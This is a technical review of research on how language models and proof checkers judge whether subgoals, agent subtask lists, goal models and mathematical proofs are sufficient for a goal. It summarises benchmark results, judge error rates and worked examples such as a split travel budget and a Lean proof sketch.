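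Weir and colleagues also used the trained judges in TreeWise, a program that answers multiple-choice questions by trying to prove each option. ChatGPT proposes about 40 decompositions of a hypothesis, and judges discard those they classify as insufficient. The program looks for passages that support the premises of the remaining decompositions and decomposes any premise it can't support. It stops when it has a complete tree or exhausts its budget.

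The experimenters replaced TreeWise's judges with RoBERTa and ChatGPT models they had trained on GPT-4's labels. TreeWise's accuracy on 340 science questions rose from 72.8% to 79.2% when it searched a curated set of facts, and from 69.0% to 73.2% when it searched Wikipedia. On 419 HotpotQA questions, it rose from 46.1% to 51.3%. A simpler tree-building method without systematic search lost about two points on HotpotQA after the same kind of change.

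The trees improved by three or four points on a score that rates each tree by its weakest step. GPT-4 rated the steps under the same rules it had used to label the training data, so the score partly measures how closely the new judges resemble GPT-4. The gain in correct answers is better evidence because GPT-4 did not grade the answers.

A judge that rejects a lot works well in this kind of search. RoBERTa rejected about 43% of sound science decompositions, but with 40 candidates the program could usually lose some without harm. An agent that has written a single plan has no other candidates, so the same judge would often make it revise a plan that was already good.

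### Current models judging claims about agents

The closest test of recent models is in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026). A language model split the claim that an agent completed its task into smaller claims, which together should be sufficient for the original. For a software repair, the smaller claims might be that the agent fixed the reported bug and that it introduced no new defects. Three models then judged whether the smaller claims were sufficient. Each cell of the table shows the average percentage of these sufficiency checks that a tree of claims passed, across 50 trees.

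| Trees written by | Judge | Software repairs | Long tasks that use supplied skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen-3.8 27B | 92 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini-3.6 Flash | 99 | 92 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 75 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B | Qwen-3.8 27B | 67 | 68 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B | Gemini-3.6 Flash | 82 | 79 |

All three judges preferred GPT-5.6's trees. Gemini was the most lenient judge of those trees, GPT-5.6 was slightly harsher, and Qwen was the harshest. Qwen was also the harshest judge of its own trees. King and colleagues had no human labels for these checks, so the table shows how similar the judges were but not how often they were right. Judges with similar averages could also have objected to different trees.

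King and colleagues also asked the judges whether a general claim kept its meaning when the model restated it for a particular task, and the judges agreed less on this question. For GPT-5.6's trees on software repairs, GPT-5.6 judged that the meaning was kept 75% of the time, Gemini 69% and Qwen 41%.

Better models are probably not the only reason these trees passed so much more often than the decompositions in RDTE. The prompt defined a successful repair as one that meets every requirement and breaks nothing, so the model could start by copying out two conditions that suffice by definition. Splitting a statement into its parts is generally easier than finding reasons for it. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) had three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, split descriptions of images into single facts. One of the authors checked 100 descriptions for each model and found that the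 facts covered 88 to 96 of them, depending on the model. Splitting the hypothesis would not produce the fact that erosion wears away canyon walls, because the hypothesis doesn't contain it.

Tests with labels from formal logic measure accuracy more clearly. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 decide whether premises in English made a conclusion true, false or uncertain, by writing a formal version and a proof. The models were right on 85% to 87% of the problems in one collection and 70% to 72% in a harder one. When they answered "true" or "false", they were right 94% to 98% of the time, so most of their errors came from failing to settle cases that had a definite answer, which is safer for an agent than settling them wrongly.

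A judge's verdict on whether an argument is valid may also depend on how believable the conclusion is. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studies this with short arguments such as "No trees are evergreens. No trees are pines. Therefore all evergreens are pines." *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition built around the problem. Its 960 arguments are split equally among the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable, so an entrant that favours believable conclusions loses marks. In another track, described in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the arguments include irrelevant sentences and entrants must identify the relevant premises. Decompositions usually concern goals that sound achievable, so a judge with this bias would tend to accept insufficient ones.

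Safety engineers do a version of this task when they assess assurance cases. An assurance case, which can run to hundreds of pages, argues that a system is safe by breaking that claim into smaller ones and supporting each with evidence. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review such cases and concluded that people still need to refine the reviews, some of which invented details or were too general to be useful. They rated how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, so the study doesn't show how often a model would accept an argument with a gap.

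### Enough for a reader, enough for a proof

RDTE's standard is looser than proof in one respect and stricter in others. A decomposition can still score 4 if it omits a fact that a ten-year-old would supply. But if the premises include the conclusion itself, such as "A suit of armour conducts electricity", the checklist gives the decomposition at most a 2, even though the conclusion follows trivially.

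A proof stays valid whatever premises are added, but new information can overturn an everyday argument. *TRACE* (2026) describes everyday patterns of argument as giving provisional support, and pairs each with questions that could defeat it. The subgoal about train doors and measured speed was never sufficient on its own under the formal definition, but a reasonable reader might accept it until they learned that the sensor can stick.

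Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, give some idea of how far apart the two standards are. They had language models translate 100 explanations from each of three collections into formal logic, then ran a theorem prover on the results. With their best method, the prover verified 32% to 41% of the explanations in a collection about everyday scenes, depending on the model, but only 5% to 9% of those in a collection about school science.

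One failed explanation was meant to show that a man and a woman on a park bench are people outside. It stated that they were at the park. That is enough for a reader, but the prover had no premise from which to conclude that they were people or that they were outside.

Some of the failures came from the translation. With GPT-4o-mini, 13% of the everyday explanations passed under an older translation method and 32% passed under the new one, before anyone changed the explanations. The low pass rates therefore overstate how many explanations had real gaps.

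Quan and colleagues then let the models revise the explanations. After up to ten rounds, 77% to 95% of the everyday explanations and 47% to 73% of the science explanations passed. The models added missing premises and dropped those that the proof didn't use, which brings an explanation closer to being both sufficient and minimal. But a revision can also fill a gap with a false premise, such as "All animals are mammals", which would complete many proofs. Quan and colleagues therefore had a model check words such as "all" and "some" against general knowledge. The prover can't do this check, so the result again depends on a language model's judgement.

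Artificial arguments avoid this problem. *JustLogic* (2025) contains 7,000 arguments that a program generated from logical formulas. A second program could therefore check them with truth tables, which list every combination of true and false, without anyone having to interpret a sentence. It confirmed that the premises of each argument are consistent and entail the stated conclusion, and that arguments labelled "true" contain no unnecessary premise. These are van Lamsweerde's three conditions.

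People have to set the standard for whether premises in ordinary language together support a conclusion. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls labels based on majority opinion "entailment by democracy". Such labels describe how people draw inferences but give no grounds for calling an inference correct. With RDTE's checklist, each verdict has stated reasons, so someone who disagrees can point to the rule they would change. A team judging decompositions could write its own checklist, with a rule, for example, that a decomposition of a safety goal always fails if it omits an assumption about a sensor, however obvious the assumption seems.

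The team could also ask the judge to state its assumptions. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) tested this on arguments with missing premises, using a language model to write the premises and a separate logical procedure to decide whether the conclusion followed. The procedure recognised more entailments when the model supplied more premises. In a decomposition, each supplied premise would be a domain assumption that an engineer could confirm or reject.

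## Software goal models and agents' subtask lists

Requirements engineers and people who build agents work with lists of subgoals. Language models now write many of these lists, and other models often review them. But hardly any published scores measure how well a model judges whether a whole list is sufficient. Researchers have mostly measured what is easier to label, such as whether one subgoal belongs under a given parent or whether a list mentions everything in the request, but a list can pass both checks and still not achieve the goal.

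### Links between pairs of goals

In *Generative Goal Modeling*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025) had GPT-4o build goal models from interviews in which students described how they used web applications for things like email, weather and travel. GPT-4o first extracted the goals, then wrote Python code that linked broad goals to narrower ones, adding two or three broad goals of its own to group the rest. Running this second step ten times for each of 15 interviews produced 150 goal models with 2,372 links.

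To score the links, the researchers shuffled together some pairs of goals that GPT-4o had linked and some that it hadn't, then decided for each pair whether one goal refined the other.

| | Researchers: related | Researchers: unrelated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o drew a link | 227 | 73 | 300 |
| GPT-4o drew no link | 80 | 170 | 250 |

GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on 397 of the 550 pairs, or 72.2%. Linking every pair would have produced 56% agreement. About three quarters of the links GPT-4o drew were right. It linked 30% of the unrelated pairs and missed 26% of the related ones.

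The share of missed links is probably much higher than 26% in a whole goal model, because most pairs in a real model have no link, while the sample contained more linked pairs than unlinked ones. An average model had about 16 links, so if it had 20 goals, 174 of its 190 possible pairs would be unlinked. In the sample, 32% of the unlinked pairs should have had a link. At that rate, GPT-4o would have missed about 56 links in such a model and drawn about 12 correct ones.

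The score also seems not to depend on which goal is the parent. In 35 cases GPT-4o reversed the relationship, for example by making an "accessible and integrated communication system" a way to achieve "share documents instantly with teammates". The other kinds of incorrect link add up to exactly 73, so Sharfuddin and Breaux apparently counted the reversed links as correct. Counting them as errors would lower the accuracy to 66%.

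The two researchers who labelled the pairs had a kappa of 0.288 on their first 50. (Kappa, like the alpha that Weir and colleagues used, measures agreement corrected for chance.) They went through their disagreements, wrote four rules, and reached 0.711 on another 50 pairs. One of them then labelled the rest alone. Under three of the rules, a goal refines another if it describes the same activity in narrower terms, is a step in the process the other describes, or is how the system supports something a person does. The fourth rule treats two goals that describe the same action as equivalent.

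None of these rules requires the narrower goals to be enough to achieve the broader one. The researchers reasonably count frequent rain notifications as a refinement of "Provide timely and accurate weather information", but a service that sent only rain alerts would not tell users about wind or heat. Sharfuddin and Breaux also state that they covered only OR-refinements, in which each subgoal is an alternative that achieves the parent by itself, and left out AND-refinements, in which several subgoals achieve it together. Although a strict reading of that definition implies that the subgoal in every correct link is sufficient, a single step of a process also counts under the rules, so the 72.2% is closer to a measure of contribution than of sufficiency.

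A goal model can be missing a subgoal even if every link in it is correct, and scoring the links wouldn't detect the omission. GPT-4o's extracted goals included no match for 76 of the 249 goals that the interviewers had written down.

An earlier experiment did use AND-refinements. In *Language models are robotic planners* (Sharfuddin and Breaux, 2024), GPT models broke down 20 household tasks, such as turning on a lamp, by completing C++ code. Part of the code marks a refinement as complete, which means that no subgoal is missing. Both the worked example in the prompt and the model answer printed in the paper carried this mark. GPT-4 Turbo's list of steps exactly matched one written by a person in 15 of the 20 tasks, but the experiment scored only the steps, not the mark. A model that continues the prompt's pattern will write "complete" whether or not it has checked for missing subgoals,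 so an agent shouldn't treat the mark as evidence that none are missing.

### Mentioning every part of a request

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a return flight and a hotel for less than £300 in total. The agent splits this into "book a flight under £200" and "book a hotel under £150". A £190 flight and a £140 hotel satisfy both subtasks but cost £330 together. A judge that only checks whether each part of the request is covered would miss this problem, because the flight and the hotel each have a subtask with a price limit.

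If the limits are a and b, the subtasks guarantee the goal only when a + b ≤ 300. They also rely on the domain assumption that there are no other charges, such as a baggage fee. Looking for the request's own figures doesn't help:

| Subtasks | Does £300 appear? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight under £200, hotel under £150 | no | no: £190 + £140 = £330 |
| Flight under £300, hotel under £300 | yes | no: £250 + £250 = £500 |
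| Flight under £180, hotel under £120 | no | yes, if there are no other charges |

A judge that requires a split to mention £300 would accept only the second one, which can overspend the most, and reject the only one that works. So coverage, meaning that the subtasks mention everything in the request, doesn't guarantee sufficiency and isn't always needed for it.

*Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system that checks whether subtasks cover the original question. A planner based on GPT-4o splits the question into subtasks and assigns them to four agents specialising in web search, code, mathematics and common sense. The list of subtasks counts as complete if it includes all the necessary information from the question. A language model called the "detector" is prompted to check whether the subtasks cover "all key aspects of the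 original task including important numbers and nouns".

The prompt's example shows why such a check is useful. A plane that can carry 300 passengers flies full from Brazil to Nigeria and returns 75% full, and the question is how many passengers it carried in total. The first subtask is to find the number of passengers on the full flight, but it doesn't state the plane's capacity, so an agent that receives only this subtask can't complete it. A detector can catch this omission by comparing the question with the subtasks, which requires little domain knowledge.

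The full system answered 43.7% of 292 test questions correctly. Without the detector, it answered 36.6% correctly, a difference of about 21 questions. Removing either of two other components lowered the score less, to 38.7% without the model that predicts which agent can handle a subtask and to 41.1% without the record of subtasks each agent had solved before. Part of the detector's gain could come from chance, since each score has a margin of error of nearly six points, or from giving the planner a second attempt, since the version with the detector also generated about 30% more text.

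None of these experiments compares the detector's verdicts with known right answers, so its rates of false acceptance and false rejection are unknown. In the closest test, a language model scored the finished plans and rated 82% of GPT-4o's own plans as complete, against 97% of those from the full system. But a detector had already checked the full system's plans for much the same thing, so a high score from a second model is hardly independent evidence. The system also got more than half of its test questions wrong. Some of those errors surely came from agents that searched or calculated badly, but the published figures don't separate them from errors in the decomposition.

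*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) has a judge rate, from 1 to 5, how well a set of subgoals covers the major phases of a recorded task. The judge also decides whether the subgoals under each parent "collectively advance" it. This is closer to a test of sufficiency because it concerns the whole set, but "advance" is weaker than "achieve". The £200 flight and the £150 hotel, for example, advance the booking of the trip but don't jointly achieve the goal.

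### Looking for faulty steps in household plans

A judge can also check a plan for steps that should be removed or added. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tested this on TEACh, a collection of recordings of people controlling a helper in a simulated home. They used 100 recordings, covering 15 household tasks and 1,408 actions, and labelled the faulty actions by hand. The judge read the goal and the list of actions, commented on each action, marked any that should be removed, and added any that were missing.

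In this paper a faulty action is the positive result. Recall is therefore the share of faults that the judge caught, and every fault it missed is a false acceptance. Hariharan and colleagues give these percentages for a single pass:

| Judge | Faults caught | Faults missed | Objections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80 | 20 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74 | 26 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74 | 26 | 85 |
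| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Rule-based program | 22 | 78 | 71 |

The models were much better than the rule-based program. DeepSeek-R1 made no false objections but missed a third of the faults. The last column doesn't show what share of sound actions the judges rejected, because that also depends on how many of the 1,408 actions were faulty.

When a planner revised the plan after each round of criticism, for up to five rounds, Gemini 2.5 improved on both counts. Depending on the planner, it caught 84% to 89% of the faults, and 96% to 99% of its objections were correct. GPT o4-mini caught more faults than before (85% to 90%) but made more false objections, and DeepSeek-R1 didn't improve with any of the planners. The abstract's "up to 90% recall and 100% precision" therefore combines the best results of two different judges. The judge and planner that reached 90% recall had 80% precision.

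The loop ended within three rounds for 96.5% of the sequences. But it ends when the judge flags no more problems, which doesn't establish that the plan works.

The published recall pools missing steps with steps to remove, so it doesn't show how often the judges noticed a missing step, which is what matters for sufficiency. If only one fault in ten were a missing step, a judge could overlook every one of them and still reach 90% recall. There is some evidence that the judges could notice missing steps, since in one case a judge correctly objected that someone had sliced the bread but never put the sandwich together.

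The judge sometimes marked a necessary step as redundant, which is worse than leaving in a wasted step because removing it makes a sufficient plan insufficient. In a plan for setting a dinner table, someone puts a plate on the table, then picks up another plate and puts that on the table too. The judge mistook the second plate for a repetition and marked the action for removal. A planner that followed this advice would set too few places.

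Hariharan and colleagues found that the judges also had trouble connecting distant steps in a long plan, such as when someone picks up an object early and uses it much later. They describe the labelling as partly subjective, and the judges had only the text, without a simulator or camera images.

### Plans that run and still fail

Another approach is to have a program carry out the subgoals and check whether the goal is achieved. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) does this for subgoals that language models write for a simulated household. A search program looks for sequences of actions that satisfy the subgoals, and the list gets the score of the best sequence found. This removes the need for a judge, but the test is lenient, because the best score shows only that some way of satisfying the subgoals achieves the goal, not that every way does. The £200 flight and £150 hotel would pass as long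 as one cheap enough combination existed.

*LLM-BabyBench* (2025) shows that a sensible-looking list of subgoals can omit much of what a goal requires. Its tasks are set in a grid of rooms and doors, and the program that carries out a model's list inserts extra subgoals where the list has gaps. On the 19 missions whose reference solution had ten or more subgoals, all seven models scored zero on the benchmark's precision measure. For one mission with eight doors and a reference list of 20 subgoals, a model wrote six subgoals, none of which opened a door. The program inserted 17 more, but the mission was still unfinished. The paper describes the six subgoals as a reasonable outline of the goal, and a judge checking for coverage might well have approved them.

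Executing a plan in a simulator reveals only the failures that the simulator represents. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a simulated kitchen to study what they call latent failures, in which every action can be carried out but the result is spoiled. For example, someone cuts raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action's preconditions are met, but the salad is contaminated and no later step can undo it.

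The kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects. For each action in a plan, a program checks the preconditions and updates the state, including which surfaces have touched raw meat. It then inspects the final state for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on. Six models each wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks in March 2026.

Lu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce failures. In self-review, the model received its own draft with a checklist and wrote a corrected plan. In "counterfactual foresight", it had to predict the consequences of each action before committing to it. The table gives the number of plans out of 100. An "error-free" plan had neither a latent failure nor an impossible action.

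| Model | Latent failure: first plan | Self-review | Foresight | Error-free: first plan | Self-review | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 14 | 17 | 13 | 35 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 16 | 20 | 11 | 44 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 29 | 24 | 17 | 27 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 42 | 35 | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46 | 39 | 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 46 | 43 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

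Foresight produced the most error-free plans for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and the paper emphasises that it cut the number of latent failures per plan by 69% and 72% for these two models. But self-review did about as well on latent failures, with reductions of 64% and 75%, and left fewer plans with any latent failure. Foresight's advantage was in preventing impossible actions. Some of its improvement may come from longer thinking, because GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort for its first plans and high effort for foresight, and Claude had extended thinking switched on only for foresight.

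A further test on GPT-5.4 separates the two parts of the foresight prompt. The figures are average failures per plan.

| Prompt | Impossible actions | Latent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Track the state | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check for hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Tracking the state made Gemini a better judge of Blocksworld plans, and in the kitchen it again prevented many impossible actions, but by itself it did not help with latent failures. A model can record that the board was used for chicken and then for lettuce and still find no broken rule, because the preconditions don't include the rule about raw meat. The hazard prompt supplied that rule by listing the shared cutting board, unwashed hands and uncooked eggs as things to look for, and the self-review checklist covered much the same hazards. In van Lamsweerde's terms, the experimenters had added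 the relevant domain assumptions. These results therefore show that models can apply such assumptions when someone points them out, but they are weaker evidence that a model would identify the right ones in an unfamiliar setting where nobody has written a checklist.

Feedback from the simulated kitchen didn't reduce latent failures either. With ReAct, a method in which the model sees the result of each action before choosing the next, GPT-5.4 averaged only 0.06 impossible actions per plan but 1.98 latent failures, nearly twice as many as with the plain prompt. The simulator reported blocked actions but no other problems. Lu and colleagues add that the extra actions gave the model more chances to spread contamination.

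Whether all of these plans were insufficient depends on the goal. A plan that fries an egg and leaves the stove on does achieve "fry an egg". Most people would also want the stove off, but they wouldn't say so, and the plain prompt didn't include it. The final inspection as published also seems to miss some real failures. Lu and colleagues give the example of a cake without baking powder, which bakes without any error but doesn't rise. The published inspection doesn't check for missing ingredients, although they are the kind of omission most like a missing subgoal.

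SIMMER tests models as planners. A model reviewing its own plan judges that plan, but it had to output only the corrected version, so the experiment doesn't record which faults the model recognised or how often it objected to parts that were sound.

### What goal-modelling tools check

Requirements engineers have begun to use tools in which several language models draft a goal model together. In *QUARE*, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned each of five copies of GPT-4o-mini a different concern, such as safety or efficiency, and had them negotiate over conflicting requirements. The tool arranges the results as a KAOS model and checks it for contradictions and structural errors. Every low-level goal must have a parent, and the graph must have no cycles, since a cycle would make a goal one of its own subgoals.

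All three tools in the comparison passed these checks on all five test systems, with no contradictions found, so the checks don't distinguish good models from bad ones. They also can't detect a missing subgoal, because deleting a subgoal from a graph without cycles never creates a cycle, and if the deleted subgoal had no children, every remaining subgoal still has a parent.

One of the paper's own examples, from a self-driving car, shows the kind of question that remains. The safety agent wanted up to 500 milliseconds to combine and verify sensor data, and the efficiency agent wanted the data within 30. After three rounds, they agreed on three subgoals under the parent "Ensure safe and efficient sensor fusion":

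- A fast path delivers data within 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases.
- When something looks abnormal, a thorough check runs in the background and takes up to 500 milliseconds.
- The car keeps planning with the fast data while the thorough check runs.

The graph is in order, but the car replans ten times a second, so it could make about five plans from suspect data in half a second. At 30 metres per second, it travels 15 metres in that time. The subgoals are sufficient for safety only if the fast data is good enough to drive on for that half second even when something looks abnormal. This domain assumption may hold for a particular car, but an engineer would have to establish it.

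Cheng and colleagues use one check that resembles a judgement of joint sufficiency. For each clause of an industry standard, the tool retrieves the most relevant requirements, and a language model decides whether they satisfy the clause fully, partly or not at all. QUARE covered 98.2% of the clauses and the other two tools about 48%. However, partial satisfaction counts as coverage, and there were no human labels to check the model's labels against. The check also compares requirements with the standard, not with their parent goal.

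The researchers did compare a model's ratings with people's on other qualities, and the differences are a reason for caution. On whether a set of requirements was feasible, the model gave QUARE 4.97 out of 5 and each rival 3.73. Two people who scored a sample without knowing which tool had produced it gave 4.30 and 4.27. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model responded strongly to explicit thresholds and references to standards, which QUARE's output contains more often. Such a model might also rate a subtask like "book a flight under £200" highly because it sets a precise limit, even though that limit doesn't determine the total cost.

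*ArgRE* (2026), another tool that builds KAOS models, likewise relies on a structurally valid graph and rule-based consistency checks. *Event-B Agent* (2026) goes further by using a model checker and a prover to test the refinement steps that a language model proposes.

Some tools add a critic. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Goal Extraction in Requirements Engineering* (Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 extracts users and their goals from a software description and breaks the goals into smaller ones. Llama 3.3 70B, the critic, scores the result out of 10. If the score is below 8.5, GPT-4 receives the criticism and tries again, up to three times.

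The system reached 61% accuracy on low-level goals, and the researchers recommend it as an aid to manual work. Removing the critic lowered performance slightly, but the critic brought no benefit when GPT-4's prompt already contained several worked examples. The critic also needed its own worked examples. Without them, it tended to give quite different drafts the same score.

The 61% measures how closely the generated goals resemble a reference list. A program converts each goal in both sets into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, matches generated goals with reference goals, and scores the similarity of each pair. This is a reasonable test of whether the system identified the right topics, but a poor test of sufficiency. "Book a hotel under £150" and "book a hotel under £120" would score as almost identical, yet the £30 difference can determine whether the trip in the example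 above stays within budget.

### Removing one subgoal

A direct test would remove one subgoal from a sufficient list and ask a judge whether the rest still achieve the goal. A search found no study that scores judges this way on goal models or subtask lists, but it was not thorough enough to rule one out. The closest results are from Weir and colleagues on arguments and King and colleagues on claims about agents.

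The formal literature is an easy source of test items. If a decomposition is sufficient and minimal, removing any one subgoal makes it insufficient by definition, so nobody has to label the items by hand. The repaired railway decomposition would supply one sufficient item and three insufficient ones, including the original pair that lets the train roll back. The prompt would have to state the domain assumptions and ask whether the subgoals logically guarantee the goal, so that a wrong verdict couldn't be blamed on an unstated assumption.

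Such a test would also need to keep list length from giving away the answer. If the flawed lists were always one item shorter, a judge could do well by counting. Replacing a needed subgoal with an irrelevant one would keep the length the same, as would weakening it, for example by requiring closed doors only when the measured speed is above walking pace.

Ordinary task lists are harder to use because they are seldom minimal. In the 2024 experiment by Sharfuddin and Breaux, one household plan for opening a bathroom window has four steps: walk to the bathroom, walk to the window, find the window, open it. Removing the last step breaks the plan. Removing "find the window" may not, since someone who has walked to the window has presumably found it, and a judge that accepted the shorter list should be marked correct.

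## Mathematical proofs marked by models and by proof checkers

A written proof is also a decomposition, because it splits a theorem into smaller claims. Someone marking it has to decide whether those claims and the reasoning between them establish the theorem. A human reader can do this, and so can a proof assistant, a program that checks every step once someone has written the proof in its formal language. Most of the recent work uses Lean. Experts have marked large collections of proofs written by language models, so experimenters can count how often a model marks the same proofs incorrectly.

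### A theorem with its lemmas left blank

Suppose the goal is to prove that 24 divides the product of any four consecutive whole numbers, such as 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 = 1,680. Someone proposes two lemmas, which are smaller results on the way to a theorem: that 3 divides the product, and that 8 does. In Lean, the decomposition looks like this:

```
theorem goal (n : ℕ) : 24 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) * (n + 3) := by
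  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) * (n + 3) := by sorry
  have h8 : 8 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) * (n + 3) := by sorry
  omega
```

The sign ∣ means "divides", and each "have" line states a lemma. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and Lean treats the lemma as proved for now. The last line calls omega, a procedure for whole-number arithmetic, which derives the goal from the two lemmas. Lean therefore accepts the sketch, with a warning that it contains "sorry". This shows that the two lemmas are sufficient for the theorem before either has been proved, so any proofs of them will complete the proof of the theorem.

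If 4 and 6 replace 3 and 8, both lemmas and the theorem are still true, and 4 × 6 is still 24, so a marker who checked each statement separately would find nothing wrong. But omega fails, because a number such as 12 can be divisible by 4 and by 6 without being divisible by 24.

A sketch can pass Lean's check even if one of its lemmas is false. For example, the theorem would follow at once from the lemma that 48 divides the product, but that lemma is false because 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 is only 24. The mistake would show up later, when nobody could prove the lemma. A rejection shows only that the last step fails as written. A true theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics whatever lemmas someone lists, so a longer last step could ignore the lemmas about 4 and 6 and prove the theorem from scratch.

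### Programs that plan with placeholders

Several theorem-proving systems work this way. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), a general-purpose language model reads a formal theorem, plans a proof in ordinary language, and writes a Lean sketch with "sorry" in place of each lemma's proof. The system then tries to prove the lemmas one at a time.

*Hilbert* (2025) describes a system that attempts a direct proof first. If that fails, it looks up relevant theorems in Lean's library, writes a sketch, and turns each placeholder into a separate theorem. Lean checks the assembled proof, with the new theorems still unproved, to confirm that the overall structure is sound. In *MechMath* (2026), a model writes a whole proof, and a program turns it into a sketch by replacing the parts that Lean rejects with the placeholder "sorry". Each gap becomes a new subgoal.

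In all three systems, the language model proposes the subgoals and Lean checks whether they together prove the theorem. A poor proposal can waste a lot of computing time, for instance on a lemma that is false or no easier than the theorem. It can't lead to a false theorem being accepted, because a finished proof contains no placeholders for unproved steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports a proof that meets this standard, took about eleven days, and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

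### How often models misjudge written proofs

Most mathematics is still written in ordinary language, where a model marking a proof cannot rely on a proof checker. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, from undergraduate exercises to doctoral exams. Experts read each proof in full and decided whether it contained a fatal error or only slips that a small correction would fix. The models being tested as judges then had to say whether each proof was valid and why.

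| Judge | Flawed proofs accepted (%) | Sound proofs rejected (%) | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7 | 21.1 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4 | 21.9 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0 | 33.1 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0 | 6.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1 | 3.6 | 35.0 |

Claude accepted almost every sound proof, but also most of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 was the best at rejecting flawed proofs, but about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. GPT-4 had the same problem, but much worse, when it judged Blocksworld plans.

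These rates come from proofs chosen to be difficult. Kong and colleagues discarded those that were easy to judge and kept those on which a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts. On the 292 proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), the older GPT-5 gave the right verdict 89.3% of the time. Rejecting every proof would have scored about 64%. On a different set of proofs, each marked by two people, the two markers agreed 90.4% of the time. A judge can therefore do about as well as human markers on one collection and still accept a quarter of the flawed proofs in another.

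Some false rejections are disagreements about how much a proof has to spell out. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections to excessive strictness, such as objecting to a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation. Experts also disagree about marks. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to olympiad problems and had two experts mark each of the 48 results out of 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert marks as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

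The false acceptances are harder to excuse. Two thirds of the proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted had errors of reasoning, such as unjustified leaps and circular arguments. Another 22% had structural errors, which include incomplete arguments. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, only 2 of its 94 failures were structural, so a model can evidently overlook gaps in other proofs even if it rarely leaves them in its own.

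*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how model judges came to approve flawed proofs. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. In other cases it supplied the missing argument itself and then credited the proof with it. The second habit would be a serious problem in a judge of subtask lists, since a model that silently adds the missing subtask will find the list sufficient.

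One of their remedies uses the habit by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. This would be easy to try on decompositions by asking the judge what it would have to add to the subgoals for the goal to follow.

Simply demanding strictness worked less well. One prompt that required a strict step-by-step check brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject many sound proofs. As a result, GPT-5.2's accuracy, averaged over sound and flawed proofs, fell by 27.3 points.

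On research problems, flawed proofs can far outnumber sound ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 model-written proofs of research problems that mathematicians had refereed, of which 13 were flawed. A judge with GPT-5.5's error rates from the table would accept about 3.5 of the flawed proofs and 2.4 of the sound ones, so more than half of its approvals would be mistaken. (The real rates on research proofs could be quite different.)

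### Proofs that have already satisfied a judge

A proof is harder to mark once it has been revised to satisfy a marker. In 2025 Huang and Yang published a pipeline in which a model writes a proof, a second copy of the model criticises it, and the first revises it until it passes five checks in a row. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's researchers ran this pipeline on 30 hard olympiad problems. On 28 of them, the pipeline's own grader gave a proof full marks five times.

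In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the experts gave the pipeline only 24.8% of the available points on these problems, or about 52 out of 210. Each problem is worth 7 points, so at most seven proofs could have received full marks. If the experts marked the same proofs, at least 21 of the 28 approvals were mistaken.

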